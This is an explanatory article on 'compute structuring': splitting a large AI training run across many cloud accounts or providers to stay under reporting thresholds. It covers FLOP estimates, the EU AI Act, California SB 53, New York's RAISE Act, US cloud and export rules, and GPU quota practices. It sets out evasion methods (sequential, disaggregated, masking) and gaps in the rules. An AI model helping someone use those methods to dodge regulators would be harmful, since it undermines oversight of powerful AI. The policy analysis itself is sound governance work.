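# Can a Large AI Training Job Be Split Across Many Small Cloud Accounts to Stay Under Compute-Reporting Thresholds?

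## Cloud computing, training compute and the idea of splitting a job

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some laws and proposals require someone to file a report, give notice or obtain a licence once a model's training compute, or a customer's use of rented machines, passes a set threshold. Many developers rent computers from cloud providers, and one who wanted to hide the size of a training job might split it across many accounts, keeping the compute used on each below the threshold.

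Whether splitting a job would work depends partly on the law, since a rule may count the pieces together. There are also practical obstacles. Providers limit how much hardware a new account can use and make at least some checks on who is paying. The separately rented machines would still have to work together closely enough to train a single model, without anyone noticing the connection.

### Measuring a training run

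A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in response to data. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each typically a single addition or multiplication. A threshold in FLOP applies to the total number of operations, whereas FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip performs per second.

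For most current language models, the formula C = 6ND gives this total, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two steps repeated for every token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about four operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters and 10 trillion (10^13) training tokens thus needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 60 percent of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose a systemic risk. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which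 is above that level.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the active ones. In practice the errors are small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 percent. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for model developers and accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 percent.

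One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision usual in training. Erben and colleagues put the achieved share at between 20 and 60 percent. At 40 percent, the 100-billion-parameter run above would take about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 2,000 H100s for about 88 days.

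The two calculations use information held by different parties. The developer knows N and D, and dividing the work among accounts changes neither. A cloud provider normally knows only how many chips it rented out and for how long. Suppose twenty accounts at several companies each held 100 of the 2,000 chips. Each account would use about 210,000 chip-hours, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and only the developer would know the total.

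### The parties to a cloud rental

Renting raw computing power, storage and networking from a cloud provider is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The largest providers include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The provider runs the data centre, including its power, cooling, networks and physical security. The customer connects remotely, installs its own software and pays for the time, either on demand, by the second or hour, or by reserving capacity for days to months. A reseller may rent capacity from the provider and rent it on to others, in which case the provider's customer is not the party using the machines. A corporate customer also has a beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow a definition from US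 financial regulation that covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. A developer who spread one job over many accounts would be a single beneficial owner behind many customers.

A cloud provider's terms of service generally keep it from reading a customer's code or data, but it records chip types, hours and network traffic for billing and maintenance. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude from privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers that these records would often be enough to estimate how much computing a customer has used. That estimate gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any one training run. Egan and Heim point out that developers also test and refine during development, so total use may be two to four times the compute of the training itself.

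Several leading AI companies own their data centres or have a close partnership with one cloud provider, so splitting a job across many small accounts would make little sense for them. The scheme would mainly interest developers that have neither.

### Why regulators chose compute as a trigger

In September 2023 Semafor reported that the White House was considering a rule that would require cloud companies to disclose customers who bought computing power above a certain threshold. An executive order that autumn set a reporting threshold for developers at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European threshold, which was based on much the same reasoning, remains.

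Timing is a large part of that reasoning. A regulator can't get proof of a dangerous capability until the model has been built and tested, but the developer settles the size of the model, the data and the cluster before training. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training phase begins whether they will exceed the threshold. Outsiders can also check the figure to some extent, since a provider can count chip-hours without reading any code. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold affects the best-funded companies and not small ones. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

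Compute thresholds matter only if compute affects what a model can do. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that language models predict text better as developers increase parameters, data and compute together. Erben and colleagues show this pattern across 231 language models, with larger training runs reaching lower error. The pattern holds for average performance, but compute is a poor predictor of performance on any single task.

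Critics reply that the link is too loose to justify legal duties. Researchers disagree on the matter, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts the literature into those who favour thresholds if regulators execute them well, those who would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only alongside other measures. There are good reasons for doubt. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so models trained with the same amount of compute become more capable over time. Developers also gain more than they used to from the stages after the main training phase. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve reasoning.

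A developer can also train with less compute and use more at inference, when the finished model answers questions. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that raising inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 above the usual optimum can typically make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. None of the threshold regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches a duty to inference. Thresholds can also miss harmful systems that need little compute to begin with. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, told Semafor that facial recognition needs far less compute than a language model and would probably escape a compute threshold.

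These objections are strong against using compute to measure danger, but weaker against using it to choose which models to examine. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for a closer look. *Beyond Training*, although critical, also keeps thresholds as a first screen.

A developer who can reach the desired capability with a smaller run has no need to split it across many accounts, and a more efficient method is probably less trouble than a covert one. Splitting appeals to developers who want the full amount of compute without the duties that come with it, and such developers will not disappear soon. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, observe that newer training methods change how a developer can arrange its chips but do not reduce the number it needs, and that frontier developers will still benefit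 from having very many.

### From bank deposits to training runs

Compute structuring means splitting or altering a computing job to avoid a rule based on compute. The term comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers began breaking large sums into smaller ones across accounts or days to avoid this (US law now treats doing so as an offence in itself). According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. If AI follows the same course, a lack of known cases while enforcement is weak would be poor evidence that structuring will stay rare once enforcement is strong.

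The comparison has limits. Two cash deposits need no contact with each other, but the pieces of a training run all have to work on the same model. Either one job passes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, to the next, or the jobs exchange updates while they run, and somebody might find either connection. There are also far fewer companies able to supply computing on this scale than there are banks. However, a cloud provider has to infer what its machines are doing, whereas a bank clerk can count cash exactly.

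Egan and Heim introduced the idea to AI policy in 2023, as a weakness in their own proposal. They wanted US cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone using compute above a threshold, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and they recognised that a customer might split a large project into sub-projects that each stay below it. They proposed making providers responsible for spotting one entity that acts as several customers, and letting providers share information with each other, though they noted that antitrust law might prevent this sharing.

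Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a provider can fairly easily connect the pieces of a job within its own data centres, but that this becomes difficult when the pieces are spread across several companies. They also argued that a well-placed threshold itself deters splitting. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would have to find more than ten capable providers and keep each share below the threshold. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that every provider recognises all the accounts of one customer. If a provider doesn't, ten accounts at one company could serve the same purpose as ten companies. The argument also assumes that the developer wants a next-generation model. A developer aiming only slightly above the threshold needs two or three pieces. *Open Problems in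 Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats the splitting of workloads across accounts and providers as an unsolved problem.

Later papers differ on how serious the problem is. Kryś and colleagues believe that low-communication training, in which separate copies of a model exchange updates only rarely, makes splitting significantly more feasible than before, and that work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow to keep up. They are unsure whether anyone will try it. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Their conclusion depends on providers identifying their customers and reporting large jobs to each other or to a central body, and they concede that this reporting exists only in part. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Seferis and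 Fist describe what providers could do, while Kryś and colleagues describe what providers were doing in 2025. The law had changed little by April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared thresholds in three jurisdictions. All three relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to tell whether a developer had spread a training run across reporting boundaries.

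Seferis and Fist distinguish three forms of compute structuring. In the sequential form, the developer runs jobs one after another on different accounts or with different providers, each starting from the checkpoint the previous job saved. In the disaggregated form, the jobs run at the same time, each training a copy of the model on its own share of the data and periodically exchanging updates with the others. In masking, the developer disguises a training job as something else, such as a weather simulation or the everyday operation of a finished model. They consider the sequential form the most straightforward and the most affordable, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change.

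## What each rule counts, and whether splitting changes the count

Splitting a training run across many cloud accounts does not change the total compute used to train the model, but each customer appears to use less, and each data centre may supply less. Some rules count compute by model, some by customer and some by facility, so the legal effect of splitting depends on the rule.

Splitting removes the duty in some cases, but in others the duty remains and splitting only hides the developer's failure to meet it. An employee, an investor or a business partner could reveal that breach years later, a risk the developer doesn't face if the duty never arose.

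### Compute counted by model

The European Union's AI Act applies its main threshold to the model. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That wording does not mention accounts, cloud providers or locations. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extends the total to all activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data).

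Training the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer divides the work equally among forty accounts, each account supplies 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 3 percent of the threshold. The model's total is still 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer still has to notify the European Commission. Running the forty jobs one after another doesn't change this, because "cumulative" covers compute used at different times.

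A developer who trained forty copies at once might argue that each copy was a separate model below the threshold. The argument is weak if the copies exchanged updates, because they all contributed to the one model the developer released. It would be stronger if the forty models never exchanged anything and the developer offered them side by side, but the developer would then have forty small models instead of a large one.

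Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore begin before training ends. The reason given in the recitals is that a developer must allocate compute for a large training run in advance. This applies especially to a developer who splits a job, because they have to plan the whole run before dividing it.

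If a developer doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. A developer may also notify the Commission and argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. For a company that merely thinks the threshold is too low, this is a lawful and probably cheaper alternative to concealment.

The Act places these duties on the model's "provider", meaning the organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. A cloud company that rents out the machines is not a provider in this sense. Hiring contractors to hold the accounts would not avoid these duties, because the organisation that commissioned the model would still be its provider. A developer that keeps its model off the European market is generally outside these duties, however many accounts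 it uses.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a lower figure: passing 10^23 FLOP indicates that a model is general-purpose if it can also generate language, or generate images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, but passing 10^23 FLOP does not by itself require them to notify the Commission. This figure also applies to the whole model, so splitting does not affect it either.

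The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", ten times the European figure. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run on one set of accounts, then 2 × 10^25 FLOP on another set for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good outputs. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total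 is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model is a frontier model.

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counted together with their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Only these larger developers face the civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. A developer that split a run and concealed it would break the law by failing to publish, but the state would not be alerted by a missing notice because none is required. The statute protects certain employees who report violations, which matters because a covert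 run on this scale would need a staff.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also counts compute by model, so the number of accounts is irrelevant. The legislature's 2025 version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum compute cost of $100 million per model. The cost test would have raised questions about discounts and prices paid through different accounts. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that test and brought the law largely into line with California's, including the $500 million revenue test.

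Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal statute that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so both laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

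### Dividing the work among companies

Splitting a job among separate companies raises a harder question than splitting it among accounts. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and also requires that this person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and sells the checkpoint to an unrelated company, which continues training with another 8 × 10^25, the total is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Neither company has used more than 10^26 itself, so on a literal reading the model would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer.

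The statute expressly counts affiliates' revenue together but not their compute. A single developer would still have trouble using this gap through shell companies, because it could hardly deny having initiated the training if it planned the run, paid for it and received the model. The text would be clearer if it also expressly combined affiliates' compute.

Under a rule of thumb in the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the example above, the second company adds as much compute as the first, so it would count as a provider and would have to consider the model's cumulative compute. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss reusing and expanding existing models as possible loopholes in compute thresholds. Those techniques are a greater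 threat to a per-model count than splitting a job across any number of cloud accounts.

### Activity counted by customer

When a rule counts compute by model, the duty falls on the developer, who knows the total. The United States has also considered placing duties on cloud providers, which see only their own customers.

The Commerce Department proposed such a rule on 29 January 2024 for US companies that offer infrastructure as a service and for foreign resellers of their products. The proposal drew on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. The second was President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110.

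The older order led to the proposal's identity programme. Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. It would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign and, for foreign customers, collect details such as name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. The provider would then have verified the identities of these customers and their beneficial owners, ensured that its foreign resellers did the same, and certified its programme to the department every year. A provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have obtained an exemption. Critics objected to the checks' cost and effect on privacy.

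The identity programme had no compute threshold and covered even small accounts and free trials, so splitting a job could not have removed the duty to check identities. A foreign developer with forty accounts would have faced forty checks, and each additional account would have given the provider another chance to notice the common owner. However, the proposal did not require providers to compare customer lists with each other, so the risk of detection would have been much greater with forty accounts at one company than with one account at each of forty companies.

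Section 7.308 of the proposal covered AI. A provider would have had to file a report within 15 days of learning of a transaction, by or on behalf of a foreign person, that resulted or could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. The department left the technical definition of such a model for a later notice.

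"Knowledge" in this context included awareness that something was highly probable, as well as certainty. The authorities could infer that awareness if a provider had consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A provider that found twenty large accounts running similar work and paid for from one source could not have protected itself by declining to look further.

A provider with only one of the twenty accounts would probably not have had to report, because it would have seen a moderately large job by an ordinary customer and had no reason to know that the job was part of something larger. The customer would not have had to report either, because section 7.308 placed the reporting duty on providers and resellers. If the foreign developer had also given its true name on every account, nobody would have broken the rule, but the government would not have learned of the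 training run. Splitting the job across providers would thus have removed the duty in practice, which it cannot do under the AI Act or SB 53.

Until the department set its own conditions, Executive Order 14110 treated a model as reportable by cloud providers only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a very large cluster within a single data centre. A foreign developer could have avoided this interim definition even more simply, without concealing anything, by training a model of any size across several data centres.

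The department took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 but has not issued a final rule, so neither part of it is binding. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind section 7.308. The revocation left the 2021 order in place, so the department still has a legal basis to return to the identity programme.

### Capacity counted by facility

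Executive Order 14110 also set a reporting threshold based on hardware. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is the combined peak speed of about 101,000 H100s.

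This limit applied to a rate of computation, whereas the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, applied to a total. The order set a much lower total, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster just under the reporting limit, running at 40 percent of its peak, could carry out 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about 290 days. Developers could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster that did not have to be reported.

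The owner of a cluster had to report it however many accounts shared it, but the report would not have shown that some of those accounts belonged to the same developer. Using several smaller data centres would have avoided the cluster threshold, though not the separate duty on developers to report models.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning these duties into quarterly reports and raising the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

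### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US rules returned to counting by facility in November 2026, with a limit more than a hundred times lower and a different legal consequence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued an interim final rule that may require a licence when an overseas data centre supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency considers comments afterwards. BIS attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

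Export controls previously covered chips but left the rental of their computing power almost untouched. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014. Under that position, supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in a third country. Such rentals led to the new rule. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using third-country data centres to get around existing restrictions.

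Under the new section 744.24 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go to a data centre of the kind described. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule as filed, provides for case-by-case review of applications. The rule is stricter than a reporting requirement because a company must wait for a licence and may be refused one, whereas it could normally go ahead after filing a report.

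The data centre must provide a "significant" volume of computing, directly or indirectly, to customers headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries and includes China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the limit at 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) at one data centre or across "linked data centers".

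TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number that it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. Reaching it takes fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 are enough.

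At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26. The rule can therefore apply to a customer whose models would never come near either threshold.

Customers can also stay under a limit on capacity by training more slowly, which would not help them under a limit on total compute. The run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example took 2,000 H100s about 88 days. Those chips have a combined TPP of 31.7 million, well over the capacity limit. With 700 H100s, or about 11.1 million TPP, the same run would take about 250 days and stay below the limit without any concealment. An extra five months would be a serious setback for a developer competing at the frontier, but a less hurried developer might accept the delay.

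### Whether the limit adds customers together

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has twenty Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s. Each customer uses about 1.6 million TPP, and together they use 31.7 million. The data centre is far above the limit if the limit covers the combined use of all such customers, but well below it if the limit applies to each customer separately.

The explanatory preamble that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with the rule's legal text does not settle the matter. In describing the licence requirement, BIS refers to computing power provided "to or for an entity headquartered in" one of the listed places. Elsewhere, including in the passage on data centres that already serve such customers, it refers to "companies". Published summaries also differ. Morrison Foerster use the plural, while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing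 Capabilities* has "an entity" and EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) has "a company". The word "aggregate" does not help much, since it could mean adding up customers or just adding up chips.

This wording greatly affects whether splitting works. If all covered customers count together, a Chinese developer gains nothing by opening twenty accounts in one data centre under twenty Chinese companies, and the operator does not need to discover that the companies are connected. If each customer counts separately, the operator has to find the connection first, then decide whether sister companies are one customer or several.

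The ultimate-parent test determines whether a customer is covered, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is treated like its parent. The test does not clearly establish whether two subsidiaries of the same parent share one allowance. Counting them together would better fit the rule's purpose, and a cautious operator will probably count all covered customers together until BIS clarifies the rule. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for industry comments.

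### Several data centres, and what the operator knows

If the work is spread over several data centres, the operator would have to count linked ones together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that a network joins so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and says digital links are enough. For example, three neighbouring buildings that work as one cloud region would be counted together. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether their facilities meet this description, and to consider keeping the computing that serves covered customers separate from the rest.

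The definition fits a single operator's network better than it fits a customer's own arrangements. A Chinese developer could rent 667 H100s from each of three unrelated companies in different countries. Each company would supply about 10.6 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the three sites are not linked, none of the companies would need a licence on this basis, and the developer would have access to about 2,000 chips. But the developer must connect the machines in some way to train one model on them, and one could argue that this connection makes the sites a unified whole. That argument is weak if the operators share nothing and do not know of each other. Even if BIS accepted it, the knowledge condition would protect an operator that could not have discovered the connection.

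"Knowledge" means much the same in the export regulations as in the 2024 proposal, so it includes awareness of a high probability, and deliberate ignorance is no defence. The new rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. That inquiry is broader than the ultimate-parent test, which concerns a company's headquarters. An operator might therefore learn that a customer has Chinese shareholders and still correctly conclude that the customer's ultimate parent is elsewhere and no licence is needed.

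If a developer hides a Chinese parent behind front companies, the operator may lack the knowledge that would trigger its duty. But the export regulations separately prohibit anyone from acting with intent to evade them, so the developer's deception is a breach even when the operator has done nothing wrong. The US may still struggle to punish a company with no presence there. The preamble also lists possible measures against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. Foreign persons involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports are restricted.

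According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the licence requirement also covers a data centre that begins to supply significant computing to covered customers after the original export. The requirement then applies to the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer. A customer who keeps adding small accounts could therefore push a data centre over the limit long after the chips arrived. The operator would have to keep a running total and know which accounts to include.

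Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt. The exemption gives customers a reason to describe other training jobs as recommender training, so an operator may have to ask what a job is for as well as who ordered it.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion elevated. This requirement depends on where the chips go, not on how much computing any customer rents. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

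The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already supplied significant computing to covered customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or face future export restrictions. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the limit and the counting method may still change.

The rule is narrower than its low limit suggests. It does not apply to American, European or Indian developers, however much capacity they rent. It also concerns chips in foreign data centres. A rental inside the United States involves no export and no transfer within a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rents machines in Virginia appears to fall outside section 744.24. The 2024 proposal would have applied to that company, but it did not become law.

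The table gives the position in December 2026. "Splitting" means using many accounts for what is really one job.

| Rule | Status | Unit counted | Who must act | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Cumulative training compute of a model, above 10^25 FLOP | Developer that places the model on the EU market | None on the duty; may hide a breach |
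| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training compute of a model, including later modifications, above 10^26 operations | Developer | None on the duty; may hide a breach. Dividing the work among independent companies is less clear |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Training compute of a model, above 10^26 operations | Developer | None on the duty; may hide a breach |
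| 2024 proposal, identity programme | Never finalised | Each foreign customer, with no minimum | Cloud provider and its foreign resellers | Would have multiplied the checks |
| 2024 proposal, section 7.308 | Never finalised; the order behind it is revoked | Transactions that could train a large model, as far as the provider knows | Cloud provider and its foreign resellers | Could have prevented the duty from arising if spread over several providers |
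| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Revoked January 2025 | Capacity in one data centre, from 10^20 operations per second | Holder of the cluster | None from extra accounts; using several smaller data centres avoided the limit |
| Remote-access rule, 15 CFR 744.24 | In force since 19 November 2026; open for comment | Capacity supplied to covered customers at one data centre or linked ones, above 12,000,000 TPP | Exporter, re-exporter or party transferring the chips, including data-centre operators | Within one data centre, depends on whether customers count together; across unlinked ones, may remove the duty |

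## What a new account can obtain on demand, and how many accounts a large job needs

The idea that many small accounts could add up to a large training run rests on general features of cloud computing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard description of these features. It lists five essential characteristics, four of which matter for splitting a training run across accounts.

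On-demand self-service means a customer can obtain server time without dealing with anyone at the provider. A developer could hardly run forty accounts if it had to talk to a salesperson for each rental. Resource pooling means the provider serves many customers from one stock of machines, so the developer doesn't need its own data centre, and its use is a small part of a much larger total. It generally can't choose which machines it gets, although it may be able to pick a country or a data centre. Rapid elasticity means the customer can add capacity quickly and release it afterwards.

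Measured service means that the provider meters what each customer uses, usually to charge for it. This lets a developer pay for three months of computing instead of buying the chips, but it also creates a record of that use. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can falsify much of the personal information they supply, but that altering billing data on hardware and hours would be highly difficult or impossible. Splitting a job across accounts therefore spreads the record over many names but still leaves every chip-hour recorded.

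Mell and Grance also write that capacity often seems unlimited to the customer. This is nearly true of a modest number of ordinary servers, which a new customer can start within minutes. But the large providers give new customers few or no AI chips until a person or an automatic check approves a request.

### From sign-up to the first AI chip

A new customer at one of the three largest providers often begins with a free trial. Google Cloud's trial offers $300 of credit to use within 90 days and requires a credit card or another payment method. Trial customers can't use more than eight processor cores at a time, request a higher quota, or add graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. On Microsoft Azure, a customer must convert a free account to pay-as-you-go before asking for higher limits, as a Microsoft moderator explained to Cuesta (2023) in *Fail requesting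 Azure Machine Learning Quota for GPU*.

Ordinary processor cores are too slow to replace AI chips. On a generous estimate, eight cores might perform a trillion operations per second. Over 90 days they would supply about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.3 million trial accounts.

A paid account can in principle use GPUs, but its GPU quota usually starts at zero. AWS measures quotas in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), slices of an ordinary processor, even for GPU servers. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in its European Sovereign Cloud edition, lists a new account's default quotas as five vCPUs in total for ordinary servers and zero for both the P family, which includes the main Nvidia training servers, and the Trn family, which uses Amazon's own training chips. A server with eight B200 GPUs needs a quota of 192 vCPUs, according to AWS.

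Azure also sets its default GPU quota at zero cores, according to Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*. Google Cloud sets one quota for each GPU model in each region and another for all GPUs in all regions, so a customer may have to get both raised. It offers no standard on-demand quota for the H200, B200, GB200 or GB300. Customers who want those chips must sign a commitment or accept machines that Google can take back.

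Cloud providers set these limits for reasons unrelated to AI regulation. Microsoft says its quotas help prevent fraud and keep usage within its capacity, and Google wants to prevent sudden spikes in use. The limits still hinder anyone who wants to open an account and start training the same afternoon.

### Asking for more

A customer requests a higher quota through an online form, separately for each region, and AWS asks what the machines are for. According to a thread on AWS's forum, *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests*, AWS approves small increases automatically but reviews large ones, and may refuse if the purpose is unclear. TU Delft, a Dutch university, tells its researchers that AWS usually handles a request in less than one working day, though the procedure varies between types of quota. AWS also raises quotas automatically as a customer's usage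 grows, so an account with a history can probably get more than a new one.

Some customers can't get any GPUs. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's forum, a paying customer wanted one small GPU to adapt a Korean speech model, but the form would accept only a number "between 0 and 0". Another customer, miend, reported in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0* that requests were refused automatically despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff replied that they could not help with a personal project. These complaints can't show how often Google refuses, because customers whose requests succeed have little reason to post, but they do show that a working credit card is not always enough to get even one GPU.

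Legitimate startups also have trouble with GPU quotas. Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, published on AWS's own site for startups, describes the quota process as complex and error-prone, with separate quotas for different ways of buying the same chip.

Depending on the type of subscription, Microsoft may also block certain Azure machines in a region even when the customer has enough quota for them. According to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*, its engineers review requests to lift some of these blocks by hand, with no promised deadline. Pay-as-you-go customers start with 20 ordinary cores per region, compared with 350 for customers with an enterprise agreement. A Microsoft employee told Siddhartha (2025), in *Azure Virtual Machine GPU vCPU Quota Increase*, that subscriptions from the company's startup programme may not be eligible for more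 GPUs.

Because Microsoft applies quotas to each subscription separately, a developer with forty subscriptions would need forty approvals and would have to give a plausible purpose for each. That many similar requests might attract attention. Each new account also has to pass the provider's identity and payment checks.

Even with an approved quota, a customer may not get a machine. Microsoft calls a quota "a credit limit on Azure resources, not a capacity guarantee", and Google gives a similar warning. If a region has run out of H100s, a customer with quota for eight of them has to wait or look elsewhere.

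### Spot capacity, reservations and contracts

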